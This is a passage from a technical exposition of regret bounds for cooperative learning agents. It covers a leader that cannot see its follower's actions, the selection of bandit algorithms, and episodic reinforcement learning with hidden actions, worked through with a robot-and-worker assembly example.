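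$$h(a^*,b^*) - h(a_t,b_t) \le \underbrace{\beta_t(a_t)}_{\text{bonus}} + \underbrace{\big[\hat\mu_t(a_t) - \bar h(a_t)\big]}_{\text{luck}} + \underbrace{\big[\bar h(a_t) - h(a_t,b_t)\big]}_{\text{follower's loss}}.$$

The last step is to sum each part over all rounds. The bonus shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as the leader repeats an action, and $1 + 1/\sqrt2 + \dots + 1/\sqrt n$ is at most $2\sqrt n$. The sum of $\sqrt{n(a)}$ over the leader's actions is largest when the leader divides its rounds evenly among them, and then it equals $\sqrt{AT}$. Apart from a small amount for first tries, the bonuses therefore add up to at most $2(\sqrt{\kappa B} + c)\sqrt{ATL}$.

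The second part is positive only through luck, because $\hat\mu_t(a_t)$ is an average over replies that were at most as good as the best one. By the same sum, it comes to at most $2c\sqrt{ATL}$. The third part is the follower's regret, which is at most $\sqrt{\kappa B\,n(a)\,L}$ after each leader action $a$, and so at most $\sqrt{\kappa ABTL}$ altogether. The total is

$$\text{joint regret} \le 3\sqrt{\kappa ABTL} + 4c\sqrt{ATL} = O\big(\sqrt{ABT\log(T/\delta)}\big).$$

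For two actions each, a million rounds, $\delta = 0.01$ and both constants equal to 1, this is about 50,000, or 0.05 per round. A robot that settled on the right would lose 300,000. (The value of $\kappa$ that theorems supply for real bandit algorithms is usually larger than 1.)

A single agent controlling both the placement and the fastening would choose among $AB$ actions, and no algorithm can guarantee it regret below order $\sqrt{ABT}$. Hiding the follower's action from the leader therefore worsens the team's regret rate by at most a logarithmic factor. Agents that know each other's algorithms and random seeds could reach the same rate by simulating each other's choices, but here the leader needs to know only $B$, $\kappa$, $T$ and $\delta$.

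The first inequality relies on the shared reward. The follower's guarantee limits the follower's loss, and so also the leader's, because both lose the same amount. Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, do not assume a shared reward and prove that if both agents use ordinary UCB, the leader's regret can be linear. They restore convergence with a bonus of $\sqrt{S_0/n(a)}$, where $S_0$ is of order $B\ln(ABT/\delta)/\varepsilon^3$ and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest gap that either agent has to detect. For a gap of 0.1, the factor $1/\varepsilon^3$ multiplies the bonus by about 32, and the leader has to know the gap in advance. In one respect, their guarantee is stronger than a regret bound, which limits only the total loss. After enough rounds, the leader's action in the last round is almost certainly the right one.

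### Logarithmic regret when the gaps are clear

If the follower's algorithm also has a gap-dependent logarithmic guarantee, the joint regret is at most a constant times

$$\sum_{a\ \text{not optimal}} \frac{B L}{\bar h(a^*) - \bar h(a)} \;+\; \sum_{a\ \text{optimal}}\ \sum_{b\ \text{not best}} \frac{L}{\bar h(a) - h(a,b)}.$$

The first sum is the reward lost by trying leader actions that are worse than the best one. Let $\Delta$ be the gap for such an action. Once the leader has taken it more than $(16\kappa B + 64c^2)L/\Delta^2$ times, its index is below $\bar h(a^*)$, while the index of the best action stays above that value, so the leader stops taking it. By then the leader has lost $\Delta$ on each of about $BL/\Delta^2$ tries, or about $BL/\Delta$ in total. By the follower's square-root guarantee, its mistakes after that action add a loss of the same order. The sum doesn't depend on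 the gaps between the follower's replies to a bad leader action, so near-ties between those replies don't increase it.

The second sum covers the leader's best action, or actions if several tie. The leader takes these in almost every round, and the follower has to learn its best reply to each, incurring the regret of an ordinary bandit learner.

In the bench example, with the values in the table above, the two sums are $2L/0.3 \approx 6.7L$ and $L/0.8 = 1.25L$, so most of the bound comes from the robot's trials of the right-hand fixture. When the number of rounds rises from a million to a trillion, $L$ goes from 18.4 to 32.2. The bound therefore less than doubles, while the square-root bound grows more than a thousandfold. However, the hidden constants are large. With $\kappa = c = 1$, the proof limits the robot to about 19,600 trips to the right in a million rounds.

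### Choosing among learning algorithms

The same mathematics describes model selection, also called corralling, in which a selector chooses among several learning algorithms. In each round the selector picks an algorithm, the algorithm picks an action, and the selector sees only the reward. The selector corresponds to the leader, and each algorithm corresponds to the follower's learner for one leader action. Donahue and colleagues point out that their two-agent setting reduces to corralling when the agents' rewards agree.

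Arora, Marinov and Mohri (2020), in *Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms*, give the example of a newspaper's website that chooses which clothing brand gets an advertising slot. The brand then uses its own private algorithm to choose the item to show. Their selector also uses a bonus based on each learner's regret bound. But they assume only that the bound holds for expected regret, so the regret in a single run can be much higher. They therefore run about $2\ln T$ copies of each learner and judge it by the copy with the median reward. Any one copy has regret above twice the bound with probability at most one half, so it is very unlikely that half the copies do.

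A drawback of the extra copies is that each has to learn for itself. Arora and colleagues' gap-dependent bound grows with $(\log T)^2$, and they asked whether the second logarithm was necessary. Kao and colleagues' bound for the same problem grows with $\log T$. It also holds when several learners tie for the best action, a case Arora and colleagues had excluded.

The copies seemed necessary because Arora and colleagues prove that a selector which runs a single copy of each learner can have almost linear regret when the learners use UCB1. This can happen if the best reply fails in its first few tries. UCB1's bonus grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds the learner has played, so the learner returns to that reply only after playing a number of rounds exponential in the number of failures. Meanwhile, the learner's average reward is poor, so the selector uses it only about $\log t$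 times in $t$ rounds. The wait in total rounds is therefore doubly exponential in the number of failures. The probability of such a bad start falls only exponentially with the number of failures, so these rare cases dominate the expected regret.

Kao and colleagues avoid this by making a stronger assumption, that the learner's guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$ for a number of rounds $T$ fixed in advance. A UCB learner can meet it by using $\ln(T/\delta)$ in its bonus instead of the logarithm of the rounds so far. The bonus is then large from the beginning, so the learner soon retries a reply that has failed a few times. Arora and colleagues had noted in an appendix that their argument fails for learners of this kind. Kao and colleagues list UCB1 among the algorithms that meet their assumption, but only a version with the larger logarithm does, because bad starts are too common in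 the original. Their theorem answers the open question for learners that know $T$. For learners that don't, the nearly linear lower bound still rules out running one copy of the original UCB1 under a selector of this type.

Growth rates also do not reliably predict performance over realistic numbers of rounds. Arora and colleagues tested their UCB-style selector on six learners over a million rounds, and it did worse than a second selector whose proven bound is worse because it includes a factor of $(\log T)^5$. When the best learner's advantage was only 0.02, the regret of the UCB-style selector exceeded the $\sqrt T$ curve they drew for comparison. Kao and colleagues report no experiments, so we don't know how their version would compare.

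### When the follower's guarantee fails

The leader's bonus is only as reliable as the follower's guarantee, which must hold separately for each leader action and at every point in the game. The leader can't check this guarantee because it never sees the follower's actions.

A follower that eventually learns well can still break this condition by learning too late. Donahue and colleagues study agents that explore for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to whatever looked best. If the leader finishes exploring first, it has only seen rewards from a follower that was still rotating through its replies, and both agents can end up with linear regret. Their example has unequal rewards, but the same failure occurs in the bench example, where the reward is shared. The robot compares 0.5 with 0.6, commits to the right-hand fixture and loses 0.3 in every remaining round. Donahue and colleagues'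 simplest remedy is for the leader to wait until the follower has finished exploring, discard the rewards from that period and then start exploring. Regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. A leader with the enlarged bonus doesn't have to wait, and its team's regret stays near $\sqrt T$, but only if the follower improves steadily from the start.

Any leader needs some such condition, however clever it is. Suppose the worker is one of two types. The first alternates between screws and glue on the left forever. The second does the same for an unknown length of time and then uses only screws. Until the change, the left passes half the parts with either type. If the robot waits on the left, it loses 0.1 a round compared with going right, and it gains nothing by waiting if the worker is the first type. If it gives up and the worker is the second type, it loses 0.3 a round.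 Arora and colleagues prove that when the delay is drawn from a suitable distribution, every selector has nearly linear regret with probability at least one half, even though the better option alone would have had regret of at most about $\sqrt T$.

This worker is artificial, but they prove a milder result for successive elimination, a standard algorithm that rotates through its actions until it has enough evidence to discard one. In their construction, the learner's own regret is at most about $T^{1/4}$, but every selector has regret of at least about $\sqrt T$ with probability one quarter.

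The leader may also assume the wrong constant $\kappa$ in the follower's guarantee. If $\kappa$ is too small, the index of a good action can fall below the action's true value and the leader may abandon it, as with an ordinary bonus. If $\kappa$ is too large, the leader wastes rounds on bad actions, roughly in proportion to $\kappa$. *Learning Rate-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same two dangers for regret balancing, a family of selectors that try to keep their learners' regret bounds equal. One version drops any learner whose results contradict its assumed bound. It may drop the best learner if the bounds are too low, or rely too much on poor ones if they are too high. *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (2020) presents an early selector based on such bounds, which also has gap-dependent guarantees.

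*Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (2023) removes the need to know the bounds. Its two balancing algorithms use the regret the learners actually incur, which can be much lower than the worst case. Since the mathematics is the same, a leader could in principle use such a method with a follower whose $\kappa$ it doesn't know.

A follower with a weaker regret bound is less of a problem if the leader knows the bound. For example, if the follower's regret after $n$ rounds is at most $n^{2/3}$, the leader can use $n^{-1/3}$ as the middle term of its index. The joint regret is then higher but still grows more slowly than $T$.

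### Many followers

Kao and colleagues extend the algorithm to a leader with $N$ followers, such as a base station with many phones. Each follower sees the leader's action and its own reward, and the leader sees only the average of all the rewards. The algorithm is unchanged, except that $B$ in the leader's bonus is now the average number of actions per follower.

Three followers with 2, 4 and 12 actions have 96 possible combinations of replies, but the bonus contains $\sqrt 6$ rather than $\sqrt{96}$, where 6 is the average number of actions per follower. Each follower learns its own best reply in parallel, so no agent has to search the combinations. The leader's average falls short by the average of the followers' regrets, and the average of $\sqrt 2$, $\sqrt 4$ and $\sqrt{12}$ is below $\sqrt 6$. The loss in average reward is again of order $\sqrt{ABT\log(T/\delta)}$, however many followers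 there are.

This works because each follower's reward depends only on the leader's action and its own. By maximising its own reward, each follower therefore also does the best it can for the average, even if it ignores the others. If two phones interfered with each other's signals, one phone's best reply could lower the other's reward, and the proof would no longer apply. When the proof does apply, the leader doesn't need to know which algorithms the followers run, so followers can join or leave with little coordination and keep their methods private.

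### Chains of agents

Suppose $D$ agents act one after another in a chain, each choosing from $A$ actions. Each agent sees the actions of those before it but not of those after it, and all of them see the same reward. Agent $d$ can treat the agents after it as a single follower with $A^{D-d}$ possible replies, so its bonus contains the factor $\sqrt{A^{D-d}}$. With $A = 10$ and $D = 3$, this factor is 10 for the first agent, about 3.2 for the second and 1 for the third, which has no followers and faces an ordinary bandit problem.

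The joint regret is of order $\sqrt{A^D D\,T\log(AT/\delta)}$. Three agents with ten actions each have 1,000 joint actions, and $\sqrt{1000\,T}$ is about 31,600 after a million rounds, or 0.03 per round. Each further agent multiplies the number of rounds needed for a given average loss by ten. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the separate factor $D$, the growth looks like this for $A = 10$:

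| Agents | Joint actions | Average loss after a million rounds | Rounds until the average loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 million |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 10 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 million |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 (no guarantee) | 10 billion |

The exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions about the reward, because even a single agent in control of the whole chain would have $A^D$ joint actions to test. (Kao and colleagues ran into similar growth in tasks with many steps, and use a different algorithm there.)

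The constants in the proof grow more than sixfold with each agent, from 2 for the last agent to 20 and then 128, and the final bound for three agents has a factor of 776. With $\delta = 0.01$, that bound drops below the largest possible loss, one point per round, only after about 21 billion rounds. The theorem establishes how regret grows, but gives three agents no useful guarantee over a realistic number of rounds. The proof does not show that the constants have to be this large.

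Without enlarged bonuses, a chain can do far worse. Researchers had already found this in tree search, where a program looks for the best sequence of moves and each level of the tree acts like one agent in the chain. UCT, a popular tree search method, uses an ordinary UCB bonus at every level. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) analyzes UCT on a chain of $D$ decisions, at each of which the program can stop or continue. Stopping at once earns $1 - 1/D$, each later stop earns $1/D$ less than the one before, and only continuing to the very end earns 1, so going further always looks worse than stopping until the program has reached the end.

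Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an error in the original proof. Their inequalities imply that with 16 decisions UCT needs more than $10^{7000}$ attempts to reach the end for the first time, although a full tree of that depth has only 65,536 paths. They also derive a bound doubly exponential in $D$ for the selection rule in AlphaGo and its successors, assuming the neural network rates both moves equally at every step. These are worst cases, and UCT's regret still grows logarithmically in the very long run. Coquelin and Munos trace the failure to bonuses that are too small to give true upper bounds on the value of a branch. They also proposed a modified UCT, which Kao and colleagues cite as an earlier use of the idea that the bonus at one level should match the regret of the level below.

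## Hidden follower actions in tasks with many steps

So far each round at the bench has been independent of the last. In many tasks, an action also changes the situation the agents face next. The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process, which has $S$ states. An action earns a reward and leads to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. An episode lasts $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon, and then the process starts again.

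In Kao and colleagues' two-agent version, each step is a round of the hidden-action game, again with $A$ leader actions and $B$ replies. Both agents see the current state before they act and see the reward and next state afterwards, but the leader never sees the follower's reply. The reward and next state depend on both actions, and neither agent knows the transition probabilities at the start.

From here on, $T$ counts episodes. Let $Q^*_h(s,a,b)$ be the expected reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode if the agents take $a$ and $b$ in state $s$ and play optimally afterwards. The value of state $s$ is $V^*_h(s) = \max_{a,b} Q^*_h(s,a,b)$. Joint regret now measures how far the pair falls short of earning $V^*_1$ in every episode.

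### The follower's world changes too

With a single decision, the follower faced an ordinary bandit after each leader action. With several steps, this is no longer true.

Suppose the robot and the worker build a piece in two steps. First the robot lays down a frame and the worker joins it with screws or glue. Then the robot mounts a motor from above or from the side, the worker has nothing more to decide, and the inspector passes or rejects the piece. The pass rates are:

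| | Motor from above | Motor from the side |
|---|---|---|
| **Screwed frame** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Glued frame** | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The best plan is to use screws and mount the motor from above. But while the robot is still choosing sides by coin toss, 55% of screwed frames pass, compared with 60% of glued ones. A worker who judges screws and glue by results will settle on glue. The robot then sees few screwed frames and has little chance to learn how to handle them. (Here the robot can tell from the frame what the worker did. In general the next state needn't reveal the reply.)

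The obvious remedy, extending the enlarged bonus from the single-decision case, leads to a regret bound that grows exponentially with the number of steps, $H$. The leader's bonus has to cover the follower's mistakes, and the follower's bonus has to cover the leader's mistakes at later steps. Those mistakes depend on the follower's mistakes later still, so each bonus has to cover all the ones after it. Kao and colleagues found that this puts a factor of $(AB)^{H/2}$ into the bound. With two actions each and ten steps, the factor is 1,024, and the number of episodes needed for a given average loss is multiplied by its square, about a million. They saw no way to avoid exponential growth in the bound, but they didn't prove that agents of this kind would really do so badly.

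Exponential growth was unavoidable for the chains of agents in the single-decision game because the reward could depend on every action in the chain. In tasks with many steps, the state summarises everything that matters about the past, so it is enough to learn about each combination of step, state and joint action. With 20 states, ten steps and two actions per agent, there are only 800 such combinations, compared with more than a million sequences of joint actions.

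### A follower that plans for both agents

Kao and colleagues' solution relies on the follower seeing everything. The worker can record that 90% of screwed frames pass when the motor goes in from above and 20% when it goes in from the side. It can then value a screwed frame at 0.9, the best the pair could do with it, rather than the 0.55 they currently achieve. The worker therefore uses screws even while the robot is still mounting motors at random. The pair loses five pieces in a hundred for a while, but the robot gets the frames it needs to learn on.

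In general, the follower estimates the best joint policy and plays its own part of it, whether or not the leader plays the other part. Its algorithm is based on UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, designed for a single agent. After each episode, the follower estimates the mean rewards $\hat R$ and transition probabilities $\hat P$ from its counts. It then works backwards from the last step to the first:

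$$Q^{\rm fol}_h(s,a,b) \leftarrow \min\Big\{\hat R_h(s,a,b) + \sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'|s,a,b)\,V^{\rm fol}_{h+1}(s') + c\sqrt{\tfrac{H^2 S L}{n_h(s,a,b)}},\ \ \text{old value}\Big\},$$

$$V^{\rm fol}_h(s) = \max_{a,b} Q^{\rm fol}_h(s,a,b).$$

Here $n_h(s,a,b)$ is the number of times the pair has taken joint action $(a,b)$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $L = \ln(T/\delta)$ as before. The maximum in the second line is over both agents' actions. When acting, the follower can choose only its own reply, so it takes the $b$ with the highest $Q^{\rm fol}_h(s,a,b)$ for the $a$ that the leader took.

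The leader can't do the same, because it doesn't know which joint action produced a reward. It uses Q-learning, which updates a running estimate of each action's value without building a model of the transitions. After each step it updates only the entry it has just used:

$$Q^{\rm lead}_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_n)\,Q^{\rm lead}_h(s,a) + \alpha_n\Big[r + V^{\rm lead}_{h+1}(s') + c'\sqrt{\tfrac{H^3 S B L}{n}}\Big], \qquad \alpha_n = \frac{H+1}{H+n}.$$

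Here $n$ is the number of times the leader has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $V^{\rm lead}_h(s)$ is the leader's highest estimate in that state, capped at $H$. The leader takes the action with the highest estimate. Both agents start with every estimate at $H$, the largest total reward possible in an episode.

Jin, Bubeck and colleagues introduced this rule in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018). They called it UCB-H, where the H stands for Hoeffding, whose inequality justifies the bonus. The learning rate $\alpha_n$ gives recent observations more weight than a plain average would. With a horizon of ten, the hundredth observation gets a weight of 10% when it arrives instead of 1%. Favoring recent observations helps because the old ones contain old estimates of the value of later states, and those estimates were far too optimistic.

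In the proof, an error grows by a factor of at most $1 + 1/H$ each time it passes to the step before, so with $H = 10$ it grows at most 2.6-fold over ten steps. Under a plain average, the corresponding factor is the sum of the first observation's weights, which is about 7.5 over a thousand visits, and ten such factors multiply to more than 500 million.

### Keeping the leader more optimistic than the follower

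Kao and colleagues' main change to UCB-H is to enlarge its bonus by a factor of $\sqrt{SB}$. With high probability, this keeps the two agents' estimates in a fixed order in every state, at every step and in every episode:

$$Q^{\rm lead}_h(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_b Q^{\rm fol}_h(s,a,b) \;\ge\; \max_b Q^*_h(s,a,b).$$

The second inequality is ordinary optimism. The first is the key lemma, and the two-step job shows why the agents need it. Suppose a robot with a small bonus gives up on mounting motors from above after a few early failures and mounts them from the side instead, where 80% of the pieces fail. The worker still believes in the plan and keeps supplying screwed frames. The worker can't correct the robot, and the worker's estimate for mounting from above never changes because the robot no longer tries it.

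When the lemma holds, the robot's estimate for "above" is at least as high as the worker's. If the robot goes in from the side anyway, its estimate for the side must be even higher, and the failures lower that estimate until the robot switches.

This is why the agents use different algorithms. The follower's UCBVI estimates come down faster than the leader's UCB-H estimates, so the leader keeps exploring while the follower works out what to do. With ten steps, 20 states, two actions per agent, a million episodes, $\delta = 0.01$ and the constants set to 1, the follower's bonus for a joint action drops below ten, the maximum total reward in an episode, after about 370 tries. The leader's bonus for one of its own actions takes about 7,400 tries to drop below ten.

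The proof of the lemma uses induction, backwards over steps and forwards over episodes. All estimates start at $H$, so the order holds initially. After that, the leader's estimate for an action is a weighted average of past rewards, past estimates of the next state and bonuses. If the order already holds at the next step, the leader's estimates of next states are at least as high as the follower's. The leader's bonus is also large enough to cover both chance and the follower's bonuses, so the leader's average is at least the average of the follower's past values of $\max_b Q^{\rm fol}_h(s,a,b)$. The follower's estimates never rise, because each update takes the minimum with the old value, so the average of its past values is at least the current value.

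The factor $\sqrt B$ accounts for the follower dividing its tries among $B$ replies. If the leader has taken an action 1,000 times and the follower has ten replies, the follower may have tried each reply only about 100 times, so its bonus for each would still be large.

With the order established, the regret splits as it did in the single-decision game. At each step the pair loses

$$V^*_h(s) - Q^*_h(s,a,b) = \big[V^*_h(s) - \max_{b'} Q^*_h(s,a,b')\big] + \big[\max_{b'} Q^*_h(s,a,b') - Q^*_h(s,a,b)\big].$$

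The first bracket is the leader's loss. The leader took the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate is at least $V^*_h(s)$, so the loss is at most the amount by which the leader overestimates that action. The second bracket is at most the amount by which the follower overestimates the joint action it has just completed.

The follower's overestimate is harder to control, because part of it comes from the value the follower assigns to the next state. In single-agent UCBVI, that value is the estimate for the action the agent then takes, so every visit improves it. Here it may be the estimate for a joint action that the leader never chooses. But by the lemma, the follower's value for the next state is at most the leader's estimate for the action the leader takes there. Visits lower that estimate, so the follower's error shrinks along with the leader's.

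### How far the bound is from the best possible

Kao and colleagues prove that the joint regret is at most of order $\sqrt{H^7S^2ABT}$, up to logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The pair can't do better than one agent controlling both actions, whose regret is at least of order $\sqrt{H^2SABT}$ in the worst case. The upper bound therefore grows at the best possible rate in $A$, $B$ and $T$, but it grows faster than the lower bound in $H$ and $S$.

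The upper bound is $\sqrt{H^5S}$ times the lower bound. With ten steps and 20 states, this factor is about 1,414, whatever the values of $A$, $B$ and $T$. To guarantee the same average loss, the upper bound therefore needs two million times as many episodes as the lower bound would suggest. If each agent has two actions, the upper bound falls below the largest possible loss only after 160 million episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms, while the lower bound's formula does so after 80.

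Much of the gap may come from the proof. This table compares bounds for the same case, all stated for $T$ episodes and without constants and logarithms:

| Who chooses the actions | Bound | Multiple of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, UCBVI (Azar and colleagues) | $\sqrt{H^2SABT}$ | 1 |
| One agent, UCB-H (Jin and colleagues) | $\sqrt{H^5SABT}$ | 32 |
| Leader and follower (Kao and colleagues) | $\sqrt{H^7S^2ABT}$ | 1,414 |

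The first row holds only when $T$ is large, here above about three million episodes.

Kao and colleagues' bound is worse than the one for single-agent UCB-H by a factor of $H\sqrt S$, about 45 here. They attribute the extra $\sqrt S$ to a technical difficulty and say they are unsure whether it is necessary. The $\sqrt S$ comes from bounding the error in the follower's whole estimated distribution over next states, which has $S$ entries. Azar and colleagues avoid this by bounding only the error in the average of $V^*$, a fixed function. Their approach doesn't directly apply to the ordering lemma, which compares two estimates that both change with the data.

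The extra $H$ enters at the end of the proof. Kao and colleagues bound the loss at each step and add up the $H$ bounds, although each bound already includes errors carried back from later steps. Jin and colleagues bound the whole regret from the first step alone. Kao and colleagues don't say whether this method would work with two agents, and they leave a tighter bound as an open question.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to them because their algorithm keeps separate counts for every step, so it doesn't use the fact that rewards and transitions follow the same rules throughout the episode. If the rules could change from step to step, the lower bound would rise to $\sqrt{H^3SABT}$ and the ratio would fall from 1,414 to 447. For a single agent in that setting, *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that matches the higher bound for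 any number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

### What the agents have to agree on

In the single-decision game, the leader could work with any follower whose regret bound it knew. For tasks with many steps, Kao and colleagues specify both agents' algorithms and leave open how to accommodate a follower that uses a different one. A follower that learned the best reply to the leader's current behaviour would be competent by ordinary standards, but it would act like the worker who settles on glue.

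The follower also has more work to do than the leader. In the example with 20 states, the leader stores 400 value estimates and updates ten of them per episode. The follower stores 800 estimates and 16,000 transition counts, and recomputes its plan after every episode. The agents don't need to communicate or simulate each other, but the leader must know $S$, $B$ and the size of the follower's bonus. Otherwise, the leader's own bonus may be too small.

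Agents that can agree on more in advance get a better regret bound. *Decentralized Multi-Player Q-Learning in Episodic Markov Decision Processes with Information Asymmetry* (Xu, Bi and Chang, 2026) studies agents that act at the same time and cannot see each other's actions. Every agent runs the same copy of UCB-H over joint actions, breaks ties by the same rule, and plays its own part of the chosen joint action. Since all of them see the same states and rewards, their Q-tables stay identical, and each agent knows what the others did. The regret is the same as for a single agent running UCB-H, and in the example its bound is 45 times lower than Kao and colleagues' bound. A leader and a follower could also use this scheme if the follower ignored the leader's action.

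Even this bound is far from practical. For two agents with three actions each, ten states and 20 steps, Xu and colleagues say the average loss falls below 0.1 per episode after roughly 100,000 episodes, but their formula, without constants and logarithms, gives about 29 billion episodes.

The scheme also fails if the agents see different rewards, because their tables stop matching. For agents that see neither each other's actions nor the same noisy rewards, Xu and colleagues propose exploring for a fixed period and then committing, with regret of order $T^{2/3}$. But their proof assumes that taking the least-tried action visits every state often enough. This assumption fails when the agents can reach some states only through a long sequence of particular actions.

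The approach is unrealistic for a robot and a human worker because the worker would have to run the robot's program in their head. Kao and colleagues' method requires less of the pair, and without such a protocol the gap between their bounds appears to remain open.

### Too many states to count

All of these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless when a state is a camera image or a set of continuous measurements. The usual remedy is function approximation, in which the agents estimate values from a limited number of features that describe each combination of state and actions. *Provably Efficient Model-free RL in Leader-Follower MDP with Linear Function Approximation* (Ghosh, 2022) does this for a leader and a follower who both aim to maximize their reward over the whole episode. When the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, each agent's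 regret after $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4T}$, however many states there are. With ten features and ten steps, that is about $3{,}200\sqrt T$. If every combination of state and actions needs its own feature, however, $d$ equals $SAB$ and the bound grows as $(SAB)^{3/2}$.

Ghosh assumes that the leader sees the follower's actions, but doesn't assume a shared reward. The leader needs to see these actions because it fits its value estimates to the features of past joint actions. Each agent also sees the other's rewards. Ghosh leaves to future work the case where the follower's action or reward is hidden.

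The guarantee is also weaker for a team than it looks, because Ghosh compares each agent only with the best it could do given the other's current behaviour. By this measure, both agents have zero regret even in the poor equilibrium of the first bench example, where the robot always goes right and the worker always uses glue. With a shared reward, the algorithm would probably do better than its guarantee, because both agents would compute the same estimates and behave much like a single optimistic learner choosing both actions.

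Allowing the agents to have different rewards complicates Ghosh's method. When the follower always takes the reply that looks best, a tiny change in its estimates can switch the reply and make the leader's value jump, which breaks the standard proof. Ghosh's agents therefore use a soft-max rule, which gives higher probability to actions that look better. With a shared reward, a small change in the estimates could change the value of the best reply only slightly, so the leader's value wouldn't jump.

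*Actions Speak What You Want* (2023) also covers large state spaces, with followers that choose by quantal response and may be myopic or plan ahead. For a myopic follower, the leader fits a response model to the follower's actions, so this leader also has to see them. Xu and colleagues, whose agents share a reward and can't see each other's actions, list function approximation as an open problem. None of these results covers a shared reward, a hidden follower action and a large state space together.

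## How the leader-follower order compares with other information gaps

In the last two sections, the follower saw the leader's action but the leader never saw the follower's. Kao and colleagues compare this with two other arrangements for a pair of agents that receive the same reward. In one, both agents know the full joint action after every round. In the other, they choose at the same moment and never find out what the other did. In the single-decision game, regret grows at the same rate in all three, up to logarithmic factors:

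| Who sees the other's action | Regret over $T$ rounds | What the agents need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | $\sqrt{ABT}$ | the same learning rule for joint actions |
| Only the follower | $\sqrt{ABT}$ | for the leader, the numbers $B$, $\kappa$, $T$ and $\delta$ |
| Neither agent | $\sqrt{ABT}$ | each other's full algorithm, tie-breaking rule and random seed |

Letting the follower see the leader's action doesn't improve the rate, but it means the agents have to agree on much less. The order of moves matters more when the two agents receive different samples of the reward.

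### Reconstructing actions that nobody sees

Agents that can't see each other's actions can sometimes work them out. The idea comes from control theory, where Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, called it the common information approach. They imagine a coordinator who knows only the information all the agents share. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule for turning its private information into an action. Since every agent has the shared information, each can work out all the prescriptions itself, and no actual coordinator is needed.

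*Online Learning for Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chang, Jafarnia-Jahromi and Jain, 2021) applies the same idea to agents that act simultaneously, can't see each other's actions and receive the same reward sample. The agents first try every joint action in an agreed order. Each agent then plays its own part of the joint action with the highest index, as in Xu and colleagues' scheme for tasks with many steps, and uses the agreed order to break ties.

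Here is how this works on the original assembly bench, where left and screws pass 90% of the time and right and glue 60%. The worker now has to pick up a fastener before seeing the part. The agreed order is left-screws, left-glue, right-screws, right-glue, and the first four verdicts are pass, reject, reject, pass. Both agents then compute the UCB1 index for all four pairs:

| Round | Left, screws | Left, glue | Right, screws | Right, glue | Robot plays | Worker plays | Verdict |
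|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 | left | screws | reject |
| 6 | 1.77 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 2.79 | right | glue | reject |
| 7 | 1.84 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.84 | left | glue | reject |

In round 5, left-screws and right-glue tie, and the agents choose left-screws because it comes first in the order. The robot puts the part on the left and knows without looking that the worker has picked up screws. When the piece fails, both agents record a failure for left-screws. Their tables still match, so both choose right-glue in round 6. In round 7, the two mismatched pairs tie, and the agents again use the order to choose between them.

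Suppose instead that the robot's program breaks the first tie in favour of left-screws and the worker's in favour of right-glue. The robot then plays left and the worker plays glue, which is the worst pair. The robot records the failure under left-screws and the worker under right-glue. In round 6, the robot goes right because it expects glue, and the worker picks up screws, expecting the part on the left. Neither agent can tell from the verdicts that their tables no longer match.

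*DCM Bandits* (2026) shows by a short induction that correctly matched agents never fall out of step, in a model of users who click on items in a list. The same argument applies here, so the pair behaves like one agent with $AB$ actions. Chang and colleagues prove that its regret is at most

$$3\sum_a \Delta_a + \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0} \frac{(6+4\sqrt2)\ln T}{\Delta_a},$$

where $a$ now stands for a joint action and $\Delta_a$ for its gap. On the bench, this is about 1,145 after a million rounds. In their simulations, agents that ignored each other and ran ordinary UCB on their own actions had linear regret.

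### The price of reconstruction

The computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and every agent must keep an index for each one. In Kao and colleagues' leader-follower method, a leader with ten actions keeps only ten averages, however many replies the follower has. *DCM Bandits* suggests that agents might avoid the exponential growth if the reward were a known function of the qualities of the individual items, but leaves this to future work.

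The agents also give up privacy, because each needs the other's complete algorithm to predict what the other will do. This could be a problem in the wireless example, where the primary and secondary users may belong to rival companies.

The agents must also agree in advance on how to handle randomness. Nguyen, Parada and Chang (2026) point out in *Improved Multiplayer Bandit Algorithms for Bernoulli Rewards* that reconstruction fails if agents break ties at random or use Thompson sampling with separate seeds. (Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each action at random and takes the action with the highest draw.) A random algorithm works if the agents share the seed, because each can then reproduce the other's draws. An agent that misses a single verdict can also fall out of sync with the other.

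A follower that sees the leader's action avoids some of these failures. In round 5, the worker would see the part on the left and compare only left-screws and left-glue, so how its program broke the tie between left-screws and right-glue wouldn't matter.

### Why private samples break the reconstruction

Now suppose two inspectors judge each piece independently, with the same pass rates. One reports to the robot and the other to the worker. Both agents still want the same thing on average, but they no longer see the same data. To make their task easier, they can see each other's actions at the end of each round.

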